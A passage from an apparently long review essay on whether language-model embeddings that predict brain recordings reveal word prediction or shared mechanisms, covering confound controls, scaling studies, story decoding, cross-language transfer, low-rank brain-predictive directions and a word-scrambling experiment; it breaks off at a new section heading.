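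| What the word vectors predicted | Above chance before onset | Better for predictable words |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity, three Sherlock Holmes listeners | yes | yes |
| Brain activity, 27 listeners to other stories | yes | no |
| Earlier word vectors | yes | yes |
| Earlier sounds, Sherlock Holmes | yes | yes |
| Earlier sounds, the 27 listeners' stories | yes | no |
| Earlier sounds, Goldstein and colleagues' podcast | yes | yes |

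In both MEG datasets, the brain results matched the sound results. In the stories heard by the 27 listeners, neither showed an advantage for predictable words. Those stories used computer-generated speech that the experimenters had altered to weaken links between neighbouring sounds, which would explain why the advantage was missing from both sets of results. The match is suggestive, but the sound measurements for those stories were also cruder, and each listener heard less than a tenth as many words as the Sherlock Holmes listeners.

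### Why the corrections failed

Schönmann and colleagues also tested the corrections that Goldstein and colleagues had used. Keeping only the first occurrence of each word pair made no difference to the control systems. Arbitrary vectors still predicted earlier sounds in all three sets of stories, so repeated pairs do not fully explain the relationships between words.

A more thorough correction is residualisation, which removes from each word's vector everything that a regression can predict from the previous word's vector:

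r = x − Ap

Here x is the word's vector, p is the previous word's vector, A is a table of fitted weights and r is the residual. After this step, the researchers could no longer predict earlier vectors from later ones. They could still predict earlier sounds, and in the two sets of natural speech their predictions were still better for predictable words.

This happens because the previous word has properties, such as its sound, that aren't weighted sums of the numbers in p. The residual has no linear relationship with those numbers, but the residual for "Holmes" still differs from the one for "Watson". A new regression can therefore learn that "Holmes" tends to follow the sounds of "Sherlock", and the same applies to the brain's response to "Sherlock". So removing information from the vectors can't remove the relationships between words from the signal the regression has to predict.

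In their published answers to reviewers, Schönmann and colleagues add that the correlations with earlier sounds in the podcast were higher than those reported for the patients' brains. They conclude that the brain recordings show no more information about upcoming words than the sound does. They propose counting activity before a word as evidence of prediction only if it contains more information about the word than a passive system does.

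The benchmark sets a useful minimum, but comparing raw correlations is biased against the brain. Noise in brain recordings lowers every correlation, while measurements of sound from an audio file contain almost no noise, so a brain that did anticipate words could easily score lower than the audio. A fair comparison would have to correct for the noise ceiling, which is difficult with a story that each person heard once. Schönmann and colleagues themselves note that MEG is noisy and that ECoG might meet the benchmark.

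They also didn't repeat the test that used GPT-2's wrong guesses, which is probably the best remaining evidence for anticipation. But that test has a similar weakness. GPT-2 computes its guess from the preceding words, so "ocean" is likely to be more closely related to "our story begins deep in the" than "rainforest" is. A regression might then predict the response to those earlier words better from "ocean" than from "rainforest", even if the listener expects nothing. The volunteers' guesses have the same problem, because they also come from the preceding words. Researchers could check this by trying to predict the podcast's earlier sounds from the wrong guesses.

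In *Language Models*, a commentary in the same journal, Antonello calls this route to apparent prediction a "mirage" and contrasts it with real predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting what comes next and correcting its errors. He argues that encoding models are correlational and need support from causal experiments. He attributes the effect partly to the contextual embeddings in the 2022 study, which can carry information about future words. That can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe and arbitrary vectors produced the effect too.

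### What remains of the case for prediction

One of the journal's reviewers asked whether the distinction makes sense. The reviewer argued that people learn the statistics of their language, so being sensitive to the relationships between words might simply be what prediction means. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a recording of the speech also contains those relationships, and nobody would say that the recording predicts words. This is a good answer about their method, which can't distinguish a listener who uses the relationships from one who merely hears the words. But it doesn't show that listeners make no use of them.

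In reply to another reviewer, who asked whether any anticipation remains once the relationships between words are accounted for, they said that the method can't tell and that their aim was to settle what should count as evidence. They do not doubt that prediction plays a part in understanding language. Many carefully controlled studies have found that reading times and brain responses vary with how predictable a word is. But these responses are measured after the word appears, so they could also reflect how hard the word is to fit into the sentence, which is what surprisal was first used to measure.

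Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the 2022 study, reply to the criticism in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*. They maintain that the follow-up analyses ruled out one confound, the information about preceding words in GPT-2's vectors. This is fair, since GloVe vectors don't contain that information. They acknowledge that researchers still debate whether early activity reflects anything beyond the relationships between words.

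An encoding model fitted to brain activity before a word begins doesn't generalize to activity after it begins, so the brain doesn't seem to produce an early copy of its response to the word. Nastase and colleagues suggest that the brain instead holds a continuous representation of the current context, anticipating features of several likely words without settling on one until the word arrives.

The idea that listeners predict many possible next words at once is plausible, and it fits GPT-2 better than the older idea that they predict a single word, because GPT-2 also computes probabilities for many words at once. But it is much harder to test, because a brain that only remembers the last few words would also represent the current context, and that representation would be related to the likely next words. Researchers can't use the early activity to distinguish these accounts unless they find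 a case where the accounts make different predictions.

### Prediction or general features

Even if the brain predicts words, this may not be why embeddings match its activity. Antonello and Huth (2024) argue in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that models trained for next-word prediction predict brain activity well because the task forces them to learn features that are useful for language in general.

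Predicting the next word well requires information about grammar and meaning. After "the keys to the cabinet", a model has to track that the subject is plural to give "were" a higher probability than "was". To predict the end of a story about a theft, it helps to represent who stole what. A model that translates English into German needs much of the same information for a different task. If brain activity also depends on grammar, topic and word meaning, then any model that represents them will predict that activity fairly well.

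Antonello and Huth found that, across many representations, the ability to predict the next word was neither the only explanation nor the best one for how well a representation matched the brain. They also found that, within a single language model, the layers that were best at predicting the next word were worse at predicting brain activity than other layers. This second result counts against the idea that the shared task explains the match, because one would then expect the best match near the output, where the model produces its prediction. It is consistent with the advantage for middle layers in the studies described earlier.

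GPT-2-like and BERT-like models nearly tied in Hadidi and colleagues' tests with averaged vectors. This also suggests that a model can match the brain without being trained on next-word prediction, since BERT learned to fill in missing words instead. Training time gives another hint. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes a comparison of 34 stages of training in which the match with the brain peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell, although training went on to 300 billion. Next-word prediction normally keeps improving long after that point.

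None of this refutes the idea that brains predict words. A child could also learn general features of language by predicting words, although Nastase and colleagues note that researchers are still working out how much prediction drives children's learning. However, if several tasks produce the same useful features, we can't infer from a match with those features which task the brain performs. Nastase and colleagues mention the finding that models match the brain better as they get better at predicting, but one of the two works they cite for it is Hadidi and colleagues' reanalysis, which mostly undercut it.

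### What a good fit can show about mechanism

The dispute over prediction is part of a larger one about what anyone can infer from a good brain score. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, write out the reasoning in formal logic. In simplified form, the argument they object to is:

1. If a model works the way the brain does, it will predict brain activity.
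2. The model predicts brain activity.
3. Therefore the model works the way the brain does.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. A quartz watch and a wind-up watch show the same time to the second for most of the day, but it would be wrong to infer that the wind-up watch contains a quartz crystal, however highly the two are correlated.

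Scientists rarely claim to be proving things by logic, so the natural reply is that a good fit can still be evidence. How much evidence it provides depends on how often models that don't work like the brain would also fit:

odds after = odds before × P(fit | shared mechanism) / P(fit | no shared mechanism)

Suppose a shared mechanism seems as likely as not, and would certainly produce a good fit. If only 10 percent of models without one would also fit, a good fit raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 50 to 91 percent. If 80 percent of them would, it rises to 56 percent. Passage labels, random vectors and the sound of a podcast have all passed tests meant to reveal something about the brain's computations, so a good fit without a shared mechanism seems to have been likely in those tests. The later experiments support this part of Guest and Martin's criticism most clearly.

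Vision researchers already knew a good deal about the order in which visual areas process an image, so they could check whether a network's layers followed the same order. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that there is no comparable account of the stages of language processing, so there is no agreed standard for a successful mapping between a language model and the brain.

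*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models with brain signals from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers matched later ones. Comparing the order is a better test of mechanism than a single score, because a model could predict the total activity well and still get the order wrong. But recurrent networks showed the same order as transformers, so the result doesn't identify one architecture. We might also expect this order from any system that starts with single words and gradually adds context.

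Nastase and colleagues agree with much of the criticism. They write that a good fit shows that the model captures features of the language also present in brain activity, but doesn't by itself show a similar architecture or algorithm. They argue more narrowly that brains and language models have converged on the same format, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents sound, grammar and meaning together, and no unit stands for a single rule or concept.

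The case for a shared mechanism rests on more than brain scores. Studies that vary sentence structure and word content separately find that both affect the same language areas, and single neurons show mixed responses to different linguistic features. Across about 100 hours of conversation, the internal vectors of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, predicted brain activity far better than phonemes or parts of speech did. These results would be surprising if the brain stored grammar as separate symbols in a separate place. Language models also show that a system can learn fluent language from examples, without built-in grammatical rules.

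The narrower claim is quite general. Nastase and colleagues note that patterns of activity across many neurons are nearly universal in the brain, including in vision and movement. Sharing this format with the brain distinguishes language models from older rule-based programs, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2 resembles the brain more than another network of similar size does, and it doesn't explain how the brain gets from one pattern to the next.

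Murphy, writing in September 2026, takes a middle position, that a match with the brain constrains the possible mechanisms without identifying one. The evidence so far fits this view well. Any account of the brain's language areas has to explain why context improves predictions, at least a little, and why middle layers do better than final ones, but many mechanisms could explain both. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier studies, which related the match to a model's size, depth or next-word skill but mostly didn't isolate the directions in the embedding that predict brain activity.

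It would help to find those directions, change them and observe the consequences. Some researchers have begun to do this with models. For example, in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to lose their match with the brain. Such experiments show what the match does for the model. Learning what it does for a person would require intervening on the brain, which is much harder.

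### Claims about meaning that need no shared mechanism

Most of the useful claims about embeddings and meaning don't depend on this dispute. Mitchell and colleagues predicted brain responses to "celery" from how often the word occurs near certain verbs in text. Their study supports the claim that brain activity contains some of the information in those counts, whatever process put it there. Researchers can also use any vectors that contain the relevant information to map which brain areas respond to social or tactile words, or to reconstruct part of what someone heard from a recording of their brain activity.

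The claim that cosine similarity tracks how close two words are in meaning also doesn't depend on a shared mechanism, and it can be tested without brain data. A clinical researcher can check whether a patient's similarity scores agree with experienced raters' judgements of the patient's speech. If they do, the scores may be useful even if a transformer and a brain have nothing in common.

A shared mechanism wouldn't establish those claims either. GPT-2 is trained to produce vectors from which it can compute the next word, and these vectors don't need to be at small angles to those of related words. Goldstein and colleagues trained a network to identify the word a patient was hearing from brain activity, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.74 with GPT-2 vectors and 0.68 with either GloVe or random vectors. Random vectors did as well as GloVe because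 the network only had to tell words apart, which doesn't require representing their meaning. GloVe did better than random vectors in the encoding analysis, however, so some of its information about how words relate is reflected in the recordings.

A shared mechanism matters when a researcher attributes a patient's score to a problem in the brain. For example, a researcher might conclude that a patient's brain has trouble predicting words because the patient's words have high surprisal under GPT-2. This assumes that GPT-2's probabilities approximate the patient's expectations. The correlation of 0.79 between GPT-2 and healthy volunteers partly supports this assumption for groups, but the volunteers were guessing someone else's words in an edited radio story. A patient may choose an unlikely word because of a failed prediction, a private association, a joke or a subject that GPT-2's training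 texts rarely covered, and surprisal doesn't distinguish between these causes.

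## The strongest evidence: long recordings, decoding, many languages and chosen sentences

Hadidi and colleagues' reanalysis of the 43-model comparison covered three small datasets, so it did not test what embeddings can predict with many hours of recordings from each person. Besides predicting responses to held-out passages, researchers have used embeddings to reconstruct stories from brain scans, predict responses to languages missing from the training data, and pick sentences that raise or lower brain activity. These results are the strongest evidence that embeddings capture something real about how the brain represents language.

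These results don't all concern the same thing. Brain activity can vary with a sentence's meaning, with its form (such as its grammar, length and word positions), or with how much work it takes to process, which changes the strength of the response. A clinician who uses embeddings to measure semantic processing needs them to predict the activity that varies with meaning.

### Larger models and longer recordings

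In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth used recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in the scanner. This gave around 33,000 scans per person, more than three times as many as LeBel and colleagues' training stories provided. Antonello's team tested their encoding models on three whole stories left out of the training data, so the test scans had no close neighbours in that data. Each person had heard these test stories five or ten times.

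The researchers compared models from two families, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Within the OPT family, the correlation with brain activity rose by about 15 percent between the smallest model and the one with 30 billion parameters, then levelled off. They suspect that a shortage of brain data caused the plateau. The 30-billion model has 7,168 numbers per token, which four time delays turn into 28,672 weights per voxel, slightly fewer than the number of scans. The next larger model has 9,216 numbers per token, so it needs 36,864 weights, more than the number of scans.

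Recording brain responses to ten times as many training stories improved the smallest model's performance by 122 percent, while using a model 240 times as large improved it by 15 percent. Experiments with an hour or less of speech per person therefore probably understate how well embeddings can predict brain activity.

The best OPT model came close to the noise ceiling in some areas, including the precuneus and parts of the auditory and prefrontal cortex. This ceiling is more trustworthy than the one from 2021 because the team estimated it from one person hearing the same story ten times, instead of treating different people as repetitions. The model still had plenty of room for improvement in the angular gyrus, which researchers usually associate with high-level language.

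Size also helped models that process sound instead of text. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, performed about 32 percent better with each tenfold increase in size, although its smallest versions started from a low baseline. So the gain from size isn't specific to meaning. A larger text model probably represents grammar, topic and word meaning better, and any of these could improve the predictions.

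Larger models have usually been trained on more text, which could also explain the improvement. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of size and training text by comparing GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 20 billion parameters but share the same training text. They used ECoG recordings of epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast, and held out each tenth of the story in turn as one contiguous block. Larger models predicted the recordings better, significantly so at about a third of the 160 electrodes, so the amount of training text can't be the whole explanation.

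Across all the families Hong and colleagues tested, the improvement levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. In the temporal pole, which many researchers regard as a hub for concepts, the largest GPT-Neo was not significantly better than the smallest, but the team had only six electrodes there. The best layer was about three-quarters of the way through the smallest model and proportionally earlier in larger ones, so researchers can't assume that the best layer in one model will also be the best in another.

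Fodor's comparison found no effect of model size, but it mostly had much less speech per person than the two studies that did. A gain of 15 percent across a 240-fold increase in size could easily disappear in noisier data. Size probably does have a small effect.

### Reconstructing a story from brain scans

Tang, LeBel, Jain and Huth (2023) ran an encoding model in the opposite direction in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. They looked for the most probable words given a person's fMRI recording, which Bayes' rule splits into two parts:

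P(words | recording) ∝ P(recording | words) × P(words)

An early GPT model supplied P(words), or how plausible a sequence of words is as English. The encoding model, which the team had fitted on 16 hours of stories per person, supplied P(recording | words), or how well the recording matches the activity expected from those words. At each step of building a transcript, the GPT model proposed continuations for several candidate transcripts, the encoding model predicted the scans each would produce, and the decoder kept the candidates whose predicted scans best matched the recording.

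On new stories, the decoder rarely found the exact words but often found the gist. When a speaker said that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, it produced a sentence about a woman who hadn't started learning to drive. It also described some of the events in short silent films, where it could not have relied on the sound of words or on sentence structure. The experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that embeddings predict brain activity partly through meaning.

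The content of the transcripts matched most of the test story better than chance. Their fluency comes from the GPT model, so it doesn't count as evidence. One of the team's measures compares the embeddings of the decoded words with those of the real words, so a transcript scores higher if it stays on the right subject. The result therefore supports a link with meaning at the level of topics and events more than at the level of individual words. The decoder needed hours of training data from the same person, and did barely better than chance when the team used other people's data instead.

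Decoding single words is a different task and gives weaker evidence about meaning, because a system can use a word's length, appearance and sound to recognise it without using its meaning. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used MEG or electroencephalography (EEG), which records from electrodes on the scalp, in 723 people who read or listened to five million words in three languages. The system could identify words that were absent from its training data. It did better with reading than with listening, and it improved with more data.

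### Fitting on some languages and predicting others

Translating a sentence keeps its meaning but changes its sounds, words and much of its grammar. A multilingual language model, trained on text in many languages, tends to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. Researchers can therefore fit an encoding model to speakers of some languages and test it on speakers of another. If the predictions are still accurate, they can't depend on the vocabulary or sounds of a particular language.

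de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2026), in *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*, did this with fMRI recordings from speakers of 21 languages. An earlier account, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (2025), describes two experiments. A third, by Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used a single story in three languages.

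| Experiment | Data for fitting | Data for testing | What the regression predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Varda and colleagues, existing recordings | 11 of 12 languages | the language left out | average activity of the language network |
| de Varda and colleagues, new recordings | the 12 languages, or one of three earlier English datasets | 9 more languages | average activity of the language network |
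| Zada and colleagues | English, Chinese or French listeners | listeners in the other languages | activity in each voxel |

Averaged over the 20 models that de Varda and colleagues tested, the correlation was about 0.23 when they fitted and tested in the same language and about 0.22 when they tested in a language left out of the fitting, so nearly all of the regression's predictive accuracy carried over. Encoding models fitted on the English datasets, which included written sentences as well as spoken stories, still predicted the responses of people listening to passages in the nine new languages.

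De Varda and colleagues attribute the transfer to meaning. Transfer was strongest for the models that gave translated sentences the most similar vectors. They also ruled out word length and word frequency as explanations, and found no sign that transfer was better between languages with similar grammar or sounds. The preprint, *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses*, says only that the shared component "appears to be related to" a shared meaning space. The abstract of the journal version states the conclusion without that hedge.

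The preprint's wording is closer to what the data support. There were only two or three people per language, and the regression predicted only the average activity of the left language network. An average shows how strongly the network responds but discards the pattern across voxels, where one would expect to find the difference between a sentence about a funeral and one about a football match. Some causes of a strong response, such as an unexpected word or a long clause, occur in every language, and a multilingual model could easily represent them the same way across languages.

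Zada and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting each voxel separately. Their encoding models transferred between speakers of English, Chinese and French in high-level language areas and in the default mode network. Language models trained on different languages also learned similar embeddings, especially in the middle layers. However, all the participants heard the same story, so an encoding model could be predicting the scenes they all pictured and the suspense they all felt.

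The two approaches have opposite weaknesses, so together they are stronger evidence of a shared response to meaning than either is alone. Studies of bilingual people are also consistent with this. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) summarises fMRI scans of English-Chinese bilinguals who read stories in both languages. The brain represented meaning in largely the same way in both, with finer differences that depended on the language. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports recordings of individual neurons in the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. The recordings suggest that bilingual people organise concepts in a common structure.

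### Choosing sentences to raise or lower activity

Most encoding studies predict responses that the researchers have already recorded. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) also used an encoding model to choose new sentences. They scanned people reading 1,000 varied sentences and fitted a GPT-2 encoding model to the average response of each reader's language network. They then searched a very large collection of text for sentences that the model predicted would produce an unusually strong or weak response, and showed them to new people. The chosen sentences strongly raised or lowered activity, as predicted.

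This is a demanding test because the researchers made their predictions in advance, for new sentences and new participants. Any leakage from neighbouring scans would have made it fail. The result shows that GPT-2's embeddings contain information about what makes the language network respond more or less strongly.

Sentences that produced strong responses differed from those that produced weak ones mainly in surprisal and in how well-formed they were. Short, ordinary statements about everyday things produced weak responses, while sentences with odd grammar or unexpected words produced strong ones. Responses were weaker again for strings that were close to nonsense, so activity was highest in the middle of the range. A plausible explanation is that the network works hardest on sentences that are difficult but still possible to interpret.

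The result therefore concerns how strongly the brain responds to a sentence. Two sentences with unrelated meanings can be equally surprising, and the encoding model would predict the same activity for both. This experiment is not evidence that distances between embeddings measure a reader's grasp of meaning, because the researchers never compared the meanings of different sentences.

It also makes the 21-language result harder to interpret, because de Varda and colleagues predicted the same kind of average. If surprisal drives the average response in English, it may well do so in other languages. The controls for word length and frequency don't remove surprisal, because a short, common word can be very unexpected in some contexts.

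A later experiment by Tuckute (2025) gives some idea of how much of the response goes beyond difficulty. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences in a very powerful scanner. The researchers looked for response patterns shared across people and found only two. One tracked how difficult a sentence was to process, and the other tracked how abstract its meaning was. Together they accounted for about 32 percent of the variance that a model could explain. The second pattern is a response to meaning, but a very coarse one. It would distinguish "justice takes time" from "the dog ate the shoe", but would do little to distinguish a dog from a shoe, since both are concrete.

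### Training a model to fit the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva intervened on the model instead of the reader. They reasoned that if the match with the brain matters for handling language, a model that loses the match should get worse at language tasks. They trained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama further on text that people had read in a scanner, either the *Harry Potter* chapter or eleven *Moth* stories.

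During this training, each model had two tasks. One was its usual task of predicting words, which kept its general language ability intact. The other involved an extra output that learned to predict the readers' voxels from the model's embeddings. The researchers put a step called gradient reversal between this output and the rest of the model. Training normally adjusts every part of a network to reduce the error. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the adjustment for the earlier layers, so while the extra output gets better at predicting the brain, the embeddings change to make its job harder. The total loss was

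L = 0.1 × L(words) + 10 × L(brain)

For the control models, the researchers repeated the procedure with the scans in scrambled order, so that they no longer matched the text. They then ran more than 200 tests of linguistic ability, in which a simple classifier had to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech or the noun a pronoun refers to, from the embeddings.

Overall, the control models beat the misaligned models significantly more often than the reverse, but the results varied. With GPT-2 and *Harry Potter*, the difference just missed significance (p = 0.055). GPT-2 and the *Moth* stories showed no consistent effect, probably because the procedure had removed less of the match. Averaged over all combinations, the control models did better in each of five areas (syntax, semantics, discourse, reasoning and morphology), but none of these differences was significant on its own.

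In a reverse experiment, the researchers trained models to fit the brain better. These models beat the controls in every combination, with significant average gains in syntax and semantics, and they usually beat the original models too.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that the match with the brain plays a crucial role in linguistic competence, but their scrambled control doesn't quite establish this. Scrambled scans have no consistent relationship with the text, so gradient reversal had little to remove from the control models. The misaligned models did lose information about the text. If that information included grammar and topic, they would probably do worse on language tests whether or not it was related to brain activity. A stronger control would remove an equal amount of information about the text that is unrelated to brain activity.

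The experiment does show that a model performs worse without the brain-predictive part of its embeddings. This is a point in favour of the optimists, since an embedding that matched the brain only through trivial features, such as the number of words per scan, would presumably lose little on a test of grammar. But the result concerns form at least as much as meaning, and it provides no direct evidence about what the corresponding brain activity does for a reader.

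### Two audits with stricter controls

The two most severe tests of language-model features in 2026 came from the same researcher and used mostly the same recordings. The controls that Jia proposed in May, described earlier, belong to a framework called L-PACT, which has four requirements:

1. The real features must predict held-out recordings better than a baseline and better than the best of several controls.
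2. The pattern of scores across electrodes or sensors must resemble the pattern that one brain recording shows when researchers compare it with another.
3. Removing a particular kind of information from the features must lower the scores in the way one would expect if the brain used that information.
4. The match must be large compared with the reliability of the brain data.

None of the 146 final cases met all the requirements. Jia reports that controls could explain every apparent match.

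Jia also ran positive controls to check that the test could be passed. An artificial signal planted in the data met all four requirements. In Brain Treebank, a set of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of people watching films, the profile from one session resembled the profile from another well enough to pass in all nine summaries. But in the podcast recordings, one listener's profile did not resemble another's reliably enough to pass in any of the nine, so a language model's failure on those recordings tells us very little.

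The data were also unbalanced, with 378 of the 414 comparisons of predictive accuracy coming from a single MEG dataset and only 18 each from the podcast and Brain Treebank. The near-absence of positive correlations is therefore mostly a finding about noisy MEG recordings in one analysis.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) used these datasets again a month later, with eight fairly small models, and found a more favourable result. Positive predictions on held-out data were widespread. In the two sets of recordings from inside the skull, the models' features also beat both the baseline and the best control in 67 of 432 comparisons, though this advantage appeared only in some participants and settings.

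The real features had up to nine competitors, so if they were no better than the rest, they would come first by chance in about one comparison in ten, or 43 of the 432. The actual count of 67 looks modestly higher, but the comparisons overlap too much for an exact calculation.

The rule is harsh, however, because it compares the model with whichever control happened to do best. Some controls also contain a good deal of language. One uses features from a model that starts afresh at each sentence but still represents the sentence's words and grammar. If the real features do worse than these controls, the brain may still be responding to language, but not to anything that depends on long context.

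When Jia compared the pattern of scores across electrodes and sensors, the language models on average did worse than the best control. Removing particular kinds of information, such as surprisal or sentence structure, from the features often changed the scores, but not selectively enough to link a type of information to a type of brain response.

### How few directions predict the brain

*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (October 2026) is the most direct attempt to find the part of an embedding that is useful for predicting brain activity. Paris and Finn of Dartmouth College looked for the smallest set of directions in the embedding that predicts brain activity as well as the whole embedding does. A direction is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, for example 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second.

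They used three datasets of people listening to natural speech. These were the nine-person podcast recordings, the film *Cars 2* from Brain Treebank (three people) and eight people's fMRI recordings from LeBel and colleagues' *Moth* dataset. The models included GPT-2, GPT2-XL, Llama 3 and an untrained GPT-2, with five layers from each. The method, reduced-rank regression, has five steps:

1. Fit an ordinary ridge encoding model to the training data, using the full embedding. This gives a table of weights, W.
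2. Calculate the brain responses that it predicts, Ŷ = XW, where X holds the embeddings.
3. Find the k patterns across voxels or electrodes that account for most of the variation in Ŷ. Call them V_k.
4. Convert these patterns back into k directions in the embedding, using A_k = W V_k.
5. Keep only each word's position along those k directions, fit a new regression to the brain data, and test it on held-out recordings.

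The researchers repeated this with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and recorded the smallest k that reached 99 percent of peak performance, for both poorly and well-predicted sites. In the podcast data, this k averaged 20. Overall, 1 to 3 percent of an embedding's dimensions were enough to recover full predictive performance, which for GPT2-XL would be 16 to 48 out of 1,600. The reduced versions often did better than the full embedding, presumably because a regression with fewer weights fits less noise.

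For comparison, Paris and Finn reduced the same embeddings by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, without using brain data. PCA usually needed hundreds of dimensions to predict brain activity as well. The directions that predict the brain are therefore mostly not those along which the model's word embeddings differ most.

Suppose, for example, that each word's vector has two numbers. The first ranges from −10 to 10 and is unrelated to brain activity, while the second ranges from −1 to 1 and determines every voxel's response. If we keep only one dimension, PCA would choose the first number and predict nothing, while reduced-rank regression would choose the second and predict every response. The cosine between two words would also depend almost entirely on the first number, so brain prediction would not justify a cosine score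 here. The same mismatch may explain why Hong and colleagues got much worse predictions after using PCA to shrink all their embeddings to a common size.

Listeners shared the useful directions. Paris and Finn found the directions using all but one of the participants, then fitted a new regression for the person left out. In the podcast and fMRI data, this regression needed about as few dimensions as when they included the person's own recordings in finding the directions, though the gap was larger for *Cars 2*. Directions found in one dataset worked less well in another, but still better than PCA. Part of the loss seems to come from the material, since the dataset pairs with the biggest loss for PCA also tended to have the biggest loss for reduced-rank regression.

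The small number doesn't mean that the brain represents language in only 20 dimensions. Paris and Finn point out that the recordings may contain too little signal to reveal more dimensions, or that the models may lack some of what the brain represents. The first explanation seems likely for a half-hour podcast, where noise would hide any weak dimensions. It would also fit with the two components that different people shared in Tuckute's experiment. The low-dimensional result isn't by itself a sign that a model has learned anything about language, because the researchers describe it as consistent across the models they tested, which included an untrained GPT-2.

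Paris and Finn tried to read properties of the words from the brain-predictive directions and from PCA spaces of the same size. Sentence position was easier to read from the brain-predictive directions in all three datasets, and so was the model's uncertainty about the next word. The result for position fits with Hadidi and colleagues' reanalysis, in which position was also important. Uncertainty is related to processing difficulty, and hence to the strength of the brain response.

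Even the loudness of the speech was easier to read from these directions. The models had received only a transcript, so loudness must correlate with something in the text, perhaps the kinds of words that speakers tend to stress. The researchers take this as a warning that features in natural speech are so closely correlated that we can't tell from a good prediction which of them matters.

The clearest sign of meaning was concreteness, or how far a word refers to something people can see or touch. It was easier to read from the brain-predictive directions in the fMRI data, but not in either set of recordings from electrodes inside the skull. The two sets of electrode recordings had similar profiles of language properties (correlated at 0.70), but neither resembled the fMRI profile. Two researchers could therefore use the same model and predict brain activity equally well while measuring responses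 to different properties of language.

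## Word meaning or sentence structure: the role-swapping experiment

"The nurse blamed the doctor" and "the doctor blamed the nurse" contain the same words but mean different things. An embedding that represents what a sentence means should therefore depend on word order and grammar as well as vocabulary. If embeddings predict brain activity because they represent sentence meaning, scrambling the words should make the predictions much worse.

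### Scrambling, deleting and replacing words

Kauf and colleagues tested this on the Pereira2018 passages from the 43-model comparison. They fitted the regression on GPT2-XL's embeddings of the original sentences. For each held-out sentence, they gave GPT2-XL an altered version and used the resulting embedding to predict the brain's response to the original, which the participants had read. If an alteration hardly lowers the score, the prediction depended little on what the alteration removed.

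One of the original sentences was "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen". Content words here are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and function words are words such as "in", "every" and "that".

| What GPT2-XL received | Correlation with the brain's response |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| The sentence with two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
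| The sentence written backwards | 0.27 |
| Only the content words | 0.28 |
| Only the nouns ("it beekeeper's interest plants pollen") | 0.21 |
| Only the function words ("in every to that") | 0.06 |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| A sentence from the same topic | 0.11 |
| A random sentence | 0.01 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

Reversing the word order of the sentence lowered the score by 24 percent, while removing the content words lowered it by 83 percent, to about the level of random words. Kauf and colleagues concluded that the match comes mainly from the meanings of the content words and much less from syntax. The pattern was similar when they also fitted the regression on altered sentences, and when they gave GPT2-XL each sentence without the rest of its passage.

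They also offer another explanation for the small effect of word order. GPT2-XL has exact access to every word in its input, so it may partly recover the original sentence from a scrambled one. Across all alterations and layers, alterations that changed the embedding more tended to have lower scores (a correlation of 0.72). The experiment therefore partly measures how much GPT2-XL's embeddings depend on word order, which may differ from how much the brain's response depends on it.

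The shuffled splits are a bigger problem, because they let a regression score well just by identifying which passage a sentence came from. The words "beekeeper", "plants" and "pollen" identify the passage about bees whatever their order, but "in every to that" could come from any passage. So we would expect a large gap between content words and function words even if the regression had learned nothing about meaning that generalizes to other passages.

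The replacement sentences fit this explanation fairly well. Another sentence from the same passage did as well as a paraphrase, although it said something different. A sentence from a different passage on the same topic did much worse, and participants had read most of those passages at a different time. The comparison is imperfect because about half the sentences in the same-passage test kept their own embeddings, as many test sets contained only one sentence from a passage and so had nothing to swap it with. But the pattern held with larger test sets, which cut that share to 17 percent.

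When Kauf and colleagues held out whole passages, even the original sentences scored only about 0.10. A 24 percent drop from that would be 0.024, which is hard to measure reliably with ten people. Their main finding may well be right, but this dataset isn't enough to show that it holds for new passages.

Readers can also usually work out what the passages mean from the words alone, without their order. Given "beekeepers", "conserve" and "plants", for example, they can infer that the beekeepers do the conserving. Kauf and colleagues point out that people tend to read "the mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the daughter received the candle. They suggest that structure might matter more for sentences like "the boy introduced the teacher to the girl", where only the word order shows who did what.

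### Separating shared words from shared meaning

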